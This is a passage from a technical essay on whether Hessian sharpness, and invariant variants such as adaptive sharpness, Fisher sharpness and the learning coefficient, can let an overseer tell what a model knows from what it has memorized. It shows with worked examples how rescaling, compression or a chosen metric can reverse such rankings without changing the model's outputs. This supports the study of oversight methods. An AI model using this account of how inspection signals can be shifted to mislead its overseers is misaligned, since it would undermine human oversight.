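The gated layers between the attention layers have far more pairs. In the usual design, one set of weights produces a gate for each channel, a second produces the number that the gate multiplies, and a third takes the result as input. An engineer can multiply a channel's weights in the second set by any nonzero number and divide its weights in the third by the same number without changing the model's output. TinyLlama, a small open model that Kim tested, has 22 layers with 5,632 such channels each, so 123,904 scales can be set independently in this way.

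The changes in the last two rows of the table don't affect curvature, because they don't stretch some weights relative to others. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows how to reorder the numbers that pass between layers without affecting the output, and *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) finds that some designs also allow rotations. Reordering and rotation preserve distances between settings of the weights, so the Hessian's eigenvalues stay the same. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) describes the shift before a LayerNorm, a layer that subtracts the average of its inputs. This shift moves the weights without stretching them, so it leaves the Hessian unchanged.

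Kim tested how much this stretching matters in trained transformers, using gradients, which engineers often take as a sign of how important a part of the model is. Each scaling factor enters the gradient once and the Hessian twice, so curvature should be at least as vulnerable to stretching.

Kim proves that rescaling a model's attention heads can put them in any order of gradient size. In one layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, Kim reversed the order of all 12 heads with scale factors between 0.159 and 4.53, and no prediction changed. In the usual tests, the scales weren't chosen to produce a particular order, but in the median of 66 tests only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three.

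The effect can be large enough to ruin a model. In one test, Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Four of those heads differed depending on whether Kim used the original weights or an equivalent rescaled set. Accuracy was 94.84% after removing the heads chosen with the rescaled weights, but only 50.92%, about the same as guessing, after removing those chosen with the original weights.

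### Comparing claims inside one checkpoint

Liew and colleagues accept the mathematics of Dinh's result but deny that it affects their method. They argue that an overseer only wants to know whether one claim is sharper than another in the same checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. Training has already fixed the checkpoint's coordinates, and nobody rescales the weights between measurements.

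This is the best reply available, but rescaling can raise the curvature of one claim while lowering that of another. The reply would succeed completely if rescaling multiplied every claim's curvature by the same factor, since that factor would drop out of any comparison.

Take a model with a single ReLU that predicts

f(x) = v · relu(ux + c),

where u = 0.1, c = 1 and v = 1. The weight c is a bias, which the model adds whatever the input. Let the inputs 0 and −9 stand for two claims, and suppose that the model's predictions for them, 1 and 0.1, are exactly right. With half the squared error as the loss, the trace at input x is

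(ux + c)² + v²(x² + 1).

The first term is the curvature along v, and the second is the curvature along u and c together. If we multiply u and c by a and divide v by a, the function doesn't change.

| u, c, v | Trace at input 0 | Trace at input −9 | Sharper claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 1 | 2 | 82.01 | Input −9 |
| 0.3, 3, ⅓ | 9.11 | 9.20 | Nearly tied |
| 1, 10, 0.1 | 100.01 | 1.82 | Input 0 |

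An overseer with the top-row checkpoint would conclude that the model knows the claim at input 0 and has merely memorized the one at −9. An overseer with the bottom-row checkpoint would conclude the opposite about the same function. Both compared claims within one fixed checkpoint, as Liew and colleagues recommend. This means both claims are measured with the same weights, but the conclusion still depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights the checkpoint contains.

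Rescaling can lower the trace only to 2 for input 0 and to about 1.81 for input −9, but this limit doesn't help here either. No single scale reaches both minimums, so making one claim look flatter can make the other look sharper.

The order reverses because the two claims' curvature is distributed differently across the parameters. Before the rescaling, input −9 has a curvature of 82 along u and c and 0.01 along v, while input 0 has a curvature of 1 in both cases. If one claim were sharper in both, no rescaling of this kind could reverse the order. An overseer could therefore measure each part of a model separately and trust a comparison only when the same claim is sharper in every part. In a transformer, that would mean checking the matrices in every head and every channel, and few pairs of claims are likely to pass.

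Liew and colleagues' second argument is that their method adds noise to the embeddings rather than the weights, and that an answer that changes when its input moves a tiny distance is fragile whatever the scale of the weights. That much is true, since, as Kim notes, the slope of the loss with respect to the inputs is the same for all equivalent sets of weights.

But Liew and colleagues' score also depends on the gradient with respect to the weights in the model's last block. They multiply the gradient's length by 1 minus the cosine of the angle through which the noise turns it. Both the length and the angle depend on how the weights are scaled.

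Suppose that both predictions in the ReLU example are 0.2 too low and that the noise raises each input by 1. With the weights in the top row of the table, input 0 scores about 140 times as high as input −9. With the weights in the bottom row, input −9 scores about 200 times as high as input 0. The score's ranking of the two claims by sharpness reverses between the rows, as the trace's does, and in each row the two rankings are opposite.

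A model with three weights can't show how often this happens in practice. The closest evidence from real transformers is Kim's test of whether the gradient for each of 48 examples exceeded a fixed threshold. Rescaling changed the result for a median of 20.8% of the examples, and for half of them in the worst case. But rescaling also made gradients larger overall, so many examples may have crossed the threshold together without changing rank. The test shows that a fixed cutoff for curvature would be unreliable, but not that real claims swap ranks.

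Rescaling also happens in practice. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which works better when the weights in a matrix cover a similar range. Kim points out that some compression tools therefore first shift scale from one part of the network to another. This step alone doesn't change what the model computes, but an overseer who measures the compressed release could get a different ranking from a developer who measures the original checkpoint.

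### What training does to the scale

The reply's claim that training determines the coordinates is better supported. A trained model's scales are not drawn at random, and some training methods strongly favour particular scales.

In the model that predicts w₁w₂x, a small step of plain gradient descent changes w₁² and w₂² by nearly the same amount, so the difference between them stays almost constant during training. Weights that start out unequal in size therefore stay unequal. Adam, the optimizer that Liew and colleagues give as their example, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In an idealized version of Adam, both weights move by equal amounts, so w₁ − w₂ stays constant.

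If training starts from (2, 0.1) and continues until the product is 1, gradient descent ends near (2.06, 0.49) with a trace of 4.5, and the idealized Adam ends near (2.33, 0.43) with a trace of 5.6. Both solutions compute the same function, but Adam's is about 25% sharper.

Most developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each step. With gradient descent, this removes the difference between w₁² and w₂², while the loss keeps w₁w₂ close to 1. The weights end up nearly equal, which in this example is also where the loss is flattest. If real training worked this neatly, a checkpoint's scales would follow a rule that an overseer could apply to other models.

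Trained models seem to be close to balanced. For eight public checkpoints, Kim calculated the rescaling factor that would make paired matrices equal in size. The factors ranged from 0.837 to 1.077, and even the most extreme would change a block of the Hessian by only about 30 to 43%. These figures fit Liew and colleagues' position better than Kim's view that the remaining imbalance is a sign that the coordinates are already arbitrary. But the figures describe whole matrices, and individual heads or channels may be less balanced. Even the mildest rescaling Kim tried changed which heads ranked highest.

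A rule that comes from training also depends on how developers set up the training. In the ReLU example, weight decay on all three weights favours almost exactly the top row of the table, where input −9 is much sharper than input 0. But many developers exempt biases from weight decay. If the bias c is exempt, the favoured weights are roughly u = 0.32, c = 3.16 and v = 0.32, which give a trace of 10.1 at input 0 and 8.3 at input −9. This reverses the order again, making input 0 sharper, although exempting the bias has no bearing on which claim the model knows.

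## Adaptive and invariant measures of sharpness

Rescaling a network's weights can change its curvature without changing its predictions, so several researchers have redesigned sharpness to be unaffected by simple rescaling. But transformers allow other changes that also leave every output the same, and the measures unaffected by all of them provide very little information about a single claim.

### Nudging each weight in proportion to its size

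Ordinary sharpness moves every weight by a similar amount, however large or small the weight is. Kwon and colleagues' adaptive sharpness, from *ASAM* (2021), limits each weight's step to a fraction of the weight's own size. It is the largest value of

L(w + δ) − L(w), over all steps δ with ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ,

where δ/|w| divides each weight's step by that weight's size, and the radius ρ is a number such as 0.1. An averaged version uses random steps instead of the worst one. For small ρ, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) show in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, the average rise in loss is ρ²/2 times

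w₁²H₁₁ + w₂²H₂₂ + …,

where H₁₁ is the curvature along the first weight, H₂₂ the curvature along the second, and so on. If rescaling multiplies a weight by a, it divides the curvature along that weight by a², so each term stays the same. This works even if every weight has its own factor, as long as the factors together leave the function unchanged.

We can apply this to the ReLU model from the rescaling example, which predicts v · relu(ux + c) with u = 0.1, c = 1 and v = 1. The prediction changes with the three weights at rates of 0, 1 and 1 at input 0, and of −9, 1 and 0.1 at input −9. Squaring these rates gives the curvatures, so the sums are

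input 0: 0.1² × 0² + 1² × 1² + 1² × 1² = 2,

input −9: 0.1² × 9² + 1² × 1² + 1² × 0.1² = 1.82.

Multiplying u and c by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the values at 2 and 1.82 but changes the trace from 2 and 82.01 to 100.01 and 1.82.

The reading is now stable, but the large difference between the two claims has disappeared. Almost all of that difference came from u, where input −9 has a curvature of 81. Because u is 0.1, adaptive sharpness reduces this to 0.81. That is reasonable if we expect every weight to be off by 1%, since such errors would affect the two claims about equally. But if we expect every weight to be off by 0.01, input −9 is more fragile in the original model, and adaptive sharpness doesn't show this.

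An overseer who applied the worst-case version to a single claim would also mostly be measuring the slope of the loss, not its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the worst-case version depends on slope at small radii away from a minimum, and training seldom minimizes the loss on any particular claim. The averaged version avoids this problem because the slope's effects cancel between steps in opposite directions. It is also simpler to compute, since it needs only the loss at randomly shifted weights, while the worst-case search typically takes about 20 steps of gradient ascent.

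Both versions still depend on confidence. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p, the curvature with respect to the score behind that probability is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The loss can therefore look flat for a false answer simply because the model is confident in it. Andriushchenko and colleagues also test a version that divides a model's output scores by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of their overall scale. However, this version measures curvature using probabilities that differ from the ones the model gives.

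### Treating each layer as a whole

Another way to remove the scale is to search all the rescaled versions of a network for the flattest. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, define their measure as the lowest trace that rescaling whole layers can reach. For a network with D layers whose blocks of the Hessian have traces T₁ to T_D, it is

D × (T₁ × T₂ × … × T_D)^(1/D).

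With two layers, this is the minimum 2√(PQ) from the rescaling example. For the ReLU model, the minimums are 2 at input 0 and 1.81 at input −9, and no single checkpoint reaches both.

Ibayashi and colleagues found a way to calculate the traces exactly in K + 1 passes through the data, where K is the number of possible answers. For a small network and 1,000 inputs, this took 0.021 seconds instead of 12.23. The method would be much less practical for a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, but random sampling can estimate the traces instead.

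Minimum sharpness allows only one scaling factor per layer. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, and each contributes 1 to the trace of the layer before it and 1 to the trace of the layer after it. The minimum sharpness is 2√(2 × 2) = 4. If we multiply one neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's function stays the same but its minimum sharpness rises to 20.2.

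*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka et al., 2020) defines relative flatness, which multiplies a layer's curvature by the size of its weights. For a layer with one neuron, it is the squared length of the neuron's weight vector times the trace of the layer's Hessian. With more neurons, we take every pair, multiply the dot product of their weight vectors by the trace of the Hessian block for that pair, and sum the results. Despite the name, a high value means the loss is sharp. The measure needs the Hessian of only one layer, though the values for several layers can be added up. Multiplying the whole network's Hessian by the squared size of all its weights wouldn't give an invariant measure, because one layer can be scaled up while another is scaled down.

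If we treat u and c as the weights of the ReLU model's first layer, we can compare all these measures.

| Measure | Input 0 | Input −9 | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 2 | 82.01 | 100.01 and 1.82 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 2 | 1.82 | Same |
| Minimum sharpness | 2 | 1.81 | Same |
| Relative flatness, both layers added | 2.01 | 82.83 | Same |

Rescaling doesn't change any of the last three measures, but they rank the claims differently. By relative flatness, input −9 is 41 times as sharp as input 0, while by the other two it is slightly flatter. Relative flatness weights the curvature along u by the size of the whole layer, which comes mostly from c, whereas adaptive sharpness uses only the size of u. Invariance alone therefore can't determine which of two claims is sharper.

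According to *FAM* (2023), relative flatness at a local minimum exactly describes how well a model withstands small changes to its features (the numbers a layer receives), if the right answer stays the same under those changes. Both conditions are doubtful for a single claim. The weights are seldom at a minimum of the claim's loss, and a small change to the features might make them represent a different film with a different director.

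### A shortcut that changes when the classifier doesn't

In practice, researchers often replace relative flatness with a simpler upper bound for the model's last layer. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this bound can change when the classifier doesn't. For one example, the bound is

‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − the sum of the squared probabilities),

where h is the list of features the last layer receives and W is its weight matrix, with one row for each possible answer. Adding the same vector to every row raises every answer's score by the same amount. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they don't change, and neither does exact relative flatness. But ‖W‖² can grow without limit.

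Suppose there are two possible answers, h is 1, and the rows of W are 1 and −1. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the bound is 0.42. Adding 10 to both rows raises the bound to 42.4 without changing either probability. Statisticians often make a less artificial shift by setting one answer's row to zero as a reference, which here gives rows of 2 and 0 and a bound of 0.84. Opazo proves that this convention doubles the bound on average over the choice of reference answer.

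The error is smaller in models that haven't been modified after training. In five image classifiers, the bound was initially 10–12% higher than necessary, and weight decay gradually removed most of the excess. Subtracting the average row from every row removes this error completely. The corrected bound can still be very loose. In models trained on modular addition, it was over 100 times the exact value.

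Opazo also found a mistake in a robustness guarantee based on the bound. The argument for the guarantee assumed that the slope of the loss is zero for each example because it is zero on average. When the features in trained image classifiers changed by 0.1%, the omitted slope term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. An overseer would risk the same mistake by using the curvature of a single claim to predict how much disturbance the claim can take.

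Adaptive sharpness changes under the same shift, because the weights grow while the curvature along each weight stays the same. In the example with two answers, adaptive sharpness rises from 0.21 to 21. The same shift is possible in language models, because their last layer has a row for every token in the vocabulary.

### A metric in place of coordinates

The general way to make curvature independent of coordinates is to specify how to measure distance. A metric gives the length of any small step from a given setting of the weights. We write it as a matrix G, so that the squared length of a step d is d·Gd. For ordinary distance, G is the identity matrix, which people usually leave out of the formulas. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that this omission is why curvature seems to depend on coordinates. They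 show that at a minimum of the loss, the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H stay the same under any smooth change of coordinates, provided that we convert G along with the weights.

Suppose we change coordinates in the model that predicts w₁w₂x so that the weights (1, 1) become (10, 0.1). A step of 1 in the new first coordinate is a step of 0.1 in the old one, so the diagonal entries of G and the curvatures along the weights both change from 1 and 1 to 0.01 and 100. Dividing each curvature by the matching entry of G gives 1 and 1, so the trace is still 2.

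This works only for someone who knows the original coordinates, because a checkpoint contains weights but no metric. An overseer who receives both versions as checkpoints and uses ordinary distance for each will get different traces. Kristiadi and colleagues leave this case to future work. Handling it requires a rule for calculating the metric from the model itself. Adaptive sharpness uses one such rule, a diagonal metric with the entry 1/w² for each weight w.

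Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Monge SAM*, propose a different metric, the identity matrix plus the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. It measures distance along the surface of the loss, and they describe their training method as invariant under reparameterization. But the gradient vanishes at a minimum, so the metric reduces to ordinary Euclidean distance there. Two rescaled copies of a trained model would again have different sharpness values unless one also transformed the identity matrix to match the rescaling.

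Kristiadi and colleagues allow any metric that gives every nonzero step a positive length. If the gradients of two claims point in different directions, an overseer can therefore make either claim look as sharp as they like relative to the other, by choosing a metric that stretches distances along one direction and shrinks them along another. The ranking now depends on the choice of metric instead of the choice of coordinates, and an overseer who chooses the metric after seeing the claims can get any ranking.

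When the loss on a claim isn't at a minimum, the coordinate-free Hessian adds a term to the ordinary second derivatives. This term combines the slope of the loss with how the metric varies from point to point.

### Changes that mix weights together

Scaling is only one of the changes that leave an attention head's output the same. Suppose a simplified head multiplies its input by each of two value weights, multiplies each result by the matching output weight, and adds the two products. With value weights (1, 0) and output weights (1, 0), the output equals the input. If we rotate both pairs by 45 degrees, each becomes about (0.71, 0.71), and the output still equals the input.

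For an input of 1 and zero error, the rotation lowers adaptive sharpness from 2 to 1 but leaves the trace at 2, as any rotation would. Scaling can change the trace but not adaptive sharpness.

*Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, ICML 2025) proposes a measure that accounts for both. The measure treats all the weight settings related by a transformer's symmetries as a single point in a smaller space, called a quotient. Sharpness is then the largest rise in loss within a given distance along geodesics, the shortest paths in that space. These paths are hard to calculate exactly. Approximating them by straight lines gives existing kinds of adaptive sharpness, so da Silva and colleagues add higher-order terms.

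The difference between a straight step and a geodesic matters for large steps. In the model that predicts w₁w₂x, one metric that is unchanged by rescaling measures each change as a percentage of the weight's current value. A straight step of length 1 can reduce a weight from 1 to 0, but a geodesic of the same length reduces it only to about 0.37, because the percentage changes compound.

Quotients also have limits. Dong and Cheng construct one for networks with a single hidden layer, but it is smooth only where the known symmetries account for all the redundancy. They have to exclude neurons that don't affect the output and neurons that duplicate each other, and trained networks can contain both.

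*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves that, under stated conditions, flatness in a quotient implies good performance on new data. The proof shows that flatness makes predictions vary smoothly with the input. It also requires the training data to include examples close to new inputs, so that a right answer on one input carries over to those nearby. This argument doesn't fit arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, well.

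### The Fisher matrix

The metric can also be computed from the model's own predictions. The Fisher information matrix, F, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small step in each direction of weight space. It is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the log-probability of an answer sampled from the model. Because F depends on the model's predictions, if the same model is described with different weight coordinates, F changes so that the measured length of each small step stays the same.

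Jang and colleagues proposed a sharpness measure based on F in 2022. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) use the trace of F⁻¹H and prove that its value at a minimum stays the same under every smooth change of the weights that preserves the function. The proof assumes that F has an inverse, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it has none in networks with redundant weights.

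The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number τ to the diagonal of F. The full matrix is also far too large to calculate for a big model, so Ahmed and colleagues keep only its diagonal and compute the sum of

Hᵢᵢ / (Fᵢᵢ + τ)

over all the weights. They acknowledge that this is only approximately invariant. It can also turn back into the measure it was meant to replace. As a model becomes very confident in the right answers, both Hᵢᵢ and Fᵢᵢ shrink toward zero. Once Fᵢᵢ is much smaller than τ, the sum is roughly the ordinary trace divided by τ.

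Even if we could calculate the exact measure, it wouldn't help to compare single claims. The following derivation is our own. Take n claims, let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on claim i, and estimate F by averaging gᵢgᵢᵀ over the claims. Let F⁺ be the pseudo-inverse, which inverts F in the directions where it isn't zero. If none of the gradients is a combination of the others, then

gᵢᵀF⁺gᵢ = n

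for every claim. This quantity is the trace of F⁺H when gᵢgᵢᵀ stands in for the claim's Hessian.

To prove this, let A be the matrix whose columns are the n gradients, so that F = AAᵀ/n. Then AᵀF⁺A = n × Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁺A. The matrix Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁺A projects onto the row space of A, so it is the n-by-n identity matrix when the columns of A are independent. In that case, every diagonal entry of AᵀF⁺A is n.

A linear change of coordinates can make any set of linearly independent gradients perpendicular and equally long, so that nothing distinguishes one claim's gradient from another's. A fully invariant measure has to give the same result in both coordinate systems, so it can't distinguish the gradients in the original coordinates either.

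In the ReLU example the loss gradients are zero, so we use the gradients of the predictions. Without damping, both claims then score exactly 2. With damping of τ = 1, the claim at input 0 scores 1.00 and the claim at input −9 scores 1.95. After the rescaling, they score 1.95 and 0.59. Damping restores a difference between the claims, but which one is sharper again depends on how the weights are scaled.

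The estimate above uses only the gradient for each claim's stated answer. The exact Fisher matrix averages over all the answers the model might give. If the gradients of the differences between answer scores are also independent across claims, a similar calculation gives

gᵢᵀF⁺gᵢ = n(1 − p)/p,

where p is the probability of the stated answer. An answer with a probability of 0.9 scores n/9 whether it is true or false. The overseer would do a lot of work to recover the model's confidence, which was available from the start.

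Independence is plausible for a few thousand varied questions with short lists of possible answers, since the model has billions of weights. It fails when claims share exactly the same support. If two of three claims have the same gradient and the third has an independent one, the first formula gives scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 3. An invariant measure can therefore detect complete overlap between claims, which is close to what Liew and colleagues mean by shared features. But overlap in a real model is usually partial, which affects the score only if we add damping or some other metric.

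### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it to a single trained network. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For very small ε, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

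V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. Each time we halve ε, we need about λ more bits to specify the weights, which connects the coefficient to the description-length argument. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution.

A bowl-shaped loss with two weights, such as w₁² + w₂², has a learning coefficient of 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has a learning coefficient of only ¼ because it stays low over a much larger region. The learning coefficient can distinguish this second loss's minimum at the origin from a perfectly flat surface, but the Hessian can't, because it is zero in both cases.

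The coefficient also stays the same under every smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Near the minimum, such a change multiplies small volumes by factors between two fixed positive numbers, which can change c but not λ. In the model that predicts w₁w₂x, rescaling from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) makes the valley of low loss about seven times narrower, but the coefficient is ½ at both points. Lau and colleagues stress that this invariance holds only in the limit, and that the volume itself is never invariant.

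However, the coefficient does not measure steepness. It is ½ for both w² and 100w². Under squared error, it is also ½ for any claim that the model fits exactly, provided the prediction responds to at least one weight. This includes inputs 0 and −9 in the ReLU example. Language models use logarithmic loss, which keeps falling as a claim's probability approaches 1, so there is usually no minimum at which to measure the coefficient.

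This is part of a general limit that follows from a standard theorem about smooth functions. Wherever the loss on a claim has a nonzero slope, some smooth change of coordinates makes the loss linear near that point, so it has no curvature there. If a measure stays the same under every such change and uses only the loss on that claim near the current weights, it can't distinguish the claim from any other with a nonzero slope. A useful measure needs more information, such as a metric or a comparison with the model's other claims.

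A low coefficient also doesn't mean that a model has learned something general. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model that blends a function that returns its input with one that looks up answers in a random table. The coefficient is 1/16 for the random table and 1/2 for the simpler function. They call the example contrived, but it shows that the coefficient measures how easily a particular model can represent a function, not how simple the function is.

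### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

For most networks nobody can calculate the learning coefficient exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by letting the weights wander around the trained model, using small training steps with added noise and a pull back toward the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start),

where n is the number of training examples. Each sample costs about as much as one training step. In linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where theory provides the right answer, the estimates were accurate.

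The sampling doesn't fully preserve the definition's invariance, because both the noise and the pull use ordinary distance between weights. For the model that predicts w₁w₂x, with 1,000 training examples and a pull of strength 100, treating the loss as quadratic gives an estimate of about 0.37 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1), though the true coefficient is ½ at both. A weaker pull shrinks this gap but lets the weights move further, where the quadratic approximation may fail. Lau and colleagues describe one of their experiments as verifying invariance to scaling, so the error may be small with suitable settings. They conjecture that their method recovers the true coefficient under certain conditions on the pull, but they haven't proved it.

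*Interpreting Complexity* extends the method to single inputs by measuring how much the loss on each one rises as the weights vary. In a test with handwritten digits, 10% of the training images had wrong labels, which the network had to memorize. The loss rose clearly more on these images than on the others. On ordinary digits, the rise didn't correlate with the initial loss, so it wasn't just another measure of how well the model did on each image.

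This is encouraging, but the readings depend on the sampling settings. In the same quadratic approximation, a reading for one input is half its damped Fisher score, and the strength of the pull sets the damping. Rescaling the weights can therefore change which of two inputs scores higher. The readings also varied with the amount of noise in a small transformer trained on modular multiplication, showing no strong pattern at high noise levels and forming spirals across the multiplication table at lower ones.

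### Choosing what to measure

The table shows how each measure responds to four changes that leave a transformer's predictions the same. The Fisher rows use the full matrix.

| Measure | One scale per layer | A separate scale per channel | Rotation between value and output matrices | Same vector added to every row of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
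| Adaptive sharpness | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Minimum sharpness | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Relative flatness, layers added | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Fisher sharpness, exact | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Fisher sharpness, damped | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Learning coefficient, exact | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Learning coefficient, sampled | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |

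Only the exact Fisher measure and the exact learning coefficient survive all four, and neither can usually distinguish two claims that the model states with equal confidence. Geodesic sharpness could do better because it removes a transformer's known symmetries without requiring invariance to every change of coordinates. But it depends on the choice of metric, and more than one metric respects those symmetries.

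The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which flatness can be a property of a model together with a metric. The best reason for an overseer to prefer one metric over another would be that it reflects a disturbance that matters for the question. For example, to find out which answers will survive compression, an overseer could base the metric on the rounding errors that compression introduces. The description-length argument supports using percentage changes, as in adaptive sharpness, if the sender states each weight to a fixed number of significant digits. Nobody has yet shown which disturbance best separates what a model knows from what it doesn't. Until someone does, an overseer should choose the metric before looking at any claims, and check whether the ranking of claims holds under another reasonable metric.

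## Does sharpness track generalization across models?

Most research on flatness compares whole models. Researchers train many networks for the same task, measure how sharp each one is, and see which do best on new data. This is the most direct test of the second premise, that what generalizes sits in flat regions of the loss and what a model has memorized sits in sharp ones.

The premise can mean three things. Flatness might correlate with generalization, so that flatter models usually generalize better. It might be sufficient, so that a very flat model always generalizes well, even if some sharp models do too. Or it might be a cause, so that making a model flatter makes it generalize better. An overseer who treats flatness as a sign of knowledge needs it to be close to sufficient, because a flat model that had only memorized its training data would mislead them.

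### The PAC-Bayes argument

The main mathematical reason to expect a link is PAC-Bayes theory, which puts an upper limit on how badly a network will probably do on new data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The theory applies to a network with random noise in its weights. Before looking at the training data, we choose a prior, which is a distribution of weights that we find plausible. Training gives a second distribution, centred on the trained weights. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training examples,

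new loss ≤ training loss + √((KL + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N).

Both losses are averages over the noise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the prior.

Suppose both distributions are bell curves with the same spread σ along every weight, and the prior is centred on the initial weights. KL is then the squared distance between the initial and final weights, divided by 2σ². Increasing σ lowers KL, but noise of that size raises the training loss by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. A flatter network can take more noise for the same rise in loss.

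For example, with 50,000 training examples, a distance of 10 and a trace of 10, noise of 0.1 raises the training loss by 0.05 and gives a KL of 5,000, so the square root is about 0.22 (with δ at 5%). If the trace is only 2.5, noise of 0.2 raises the loss by the same 0.05, but the KL falls to 1,250 and the square root to 0.11. This is the same as the description-length argument, with KL in place of the number of bits.

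The theory assumes that the training examples are independent and come from the same source as the new data. It also doesn't directly cover the network without noise. Its biggest limitation is that comparing two networks' upper limits doesn't show which network does better. A flat network with a limit of 0.16 can do worse than a sharp one with a limit of 0.27, as long as both stay below their limits. A bound of this kind proves only that flat minima have a better guarantee, though Ahmed and colleagues conclude from one that flat minima provably generalize better. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the VC dimension, another famous quantity in such bounds, typically correlates with generalization in the opposite direction to what its bound suggests.

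The guarantee also depends on how far the weights have moved from the prior. If they have moved a long way, even a flat network can have a large KL and a poor guarantee.

*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a more informal, intuitive argument, which treats the loss surface for new data as a randomly perturbed copy of the training surface. A small shift in the surface hardly changes the loss at the bottom of a wide valley but raises it a lot at the bottom of a narrow one. The argument assumes that the shift is small and doesn't favour some networks over others.

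### The early studies

Andriushchenko and colleagues trace the modern interest in sharpness to Keskar and colleagues (2017). Networks trained with large batches, meaning many examples per training step, often do worse on new data, and Keskar and colleagues found that these networks also end up in sharper minima.

Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested the link more systematically by training a large set of image classifiers while varying many training settings. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Sharpness correlated strongly with generalization, and more strongly than measures based on the size of the weights did.

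Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) objected that this method can hide failures, because a measure can look good on average and still fail badly whenever a particular setting changes. They argued for judging measures by how robust they are across settings. This robustness matters to an overseer, who has to judge one particular model that may not resemble the average.

Reparameterization makes the early correlations even harder to interpret. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that anyone could change the correlation just by rescaling some of the networks.

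### Transformers and larger datasets

Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with larger models and with adaptive sharpness, which this kind of rescaling can't change. They compared only models with the same architecture and training examples, and used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well sharpness and test error agreed. This correlation is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower test error. If flatter models generalize better, the correlation should be well above zero.

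They tested six groups of models:

| Models | Correlation on ordinary test data | Correlation on other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | −0.55 to 0.46 | −0.60 to 0.44 |
| Vision transformers first trained on a larger version of ImageNet | −0.49 to −0.02 | −0.53 to 0.11 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.21 to 0.20 | −0.67 to 0.26 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | −0.37 to 0.05 | −0.58 to 0.24 |
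| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.53 to 0.30 | −0.62 to 0.24 |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.68 to −0.04 | −0.63 to 0.08 |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, CLIP is a model that links images to text, and ResNets are an older kind of image classifier. The ranges cover 12 versions of adaptive sharpness for the first four groups, and 48 versions of ordinary and adaptive sharpness for the last two. The versions differ in whether they use random or worst-case steps, in step size, and in whether they first normalize the model's output scores.

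The result depends heavily on which version of sharpness is measured. The first row covers 56 models with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. With random steps and normalized scores, the flatter model did better in up to 73% of pairs, but without the normalization it did better in as few as 23%. Testing only the first version on these models could have suggested that sharpness tracks generalization, but the same version gave negative correlations in the second row.

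The BERT models are the closest to an overseer's problem. BERT is a small language model, and MNLI is a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 50 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. All 50 did about equally well on MNLI, but their scores varied widely on HANS, a test that catches models relying on shortcuts such as words the two sentences share. In one part of HANS, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Some copies had evidently learned something much closer to the real rule than others had, but sharpness didn't identify them. Most of the correlations on HANS were weak and negative, and the strongest, −0.58, means the sharper copies tended to do better.

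Results in the older setting didn't support the hypothesis either. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1% training error so that the slope of the loss wouldn't dominate the measurements. Among the vision transformers, all 48 correlations between sharpness and ordinary test error were negative, and models with the same test error could differ tenfold in sharpness.

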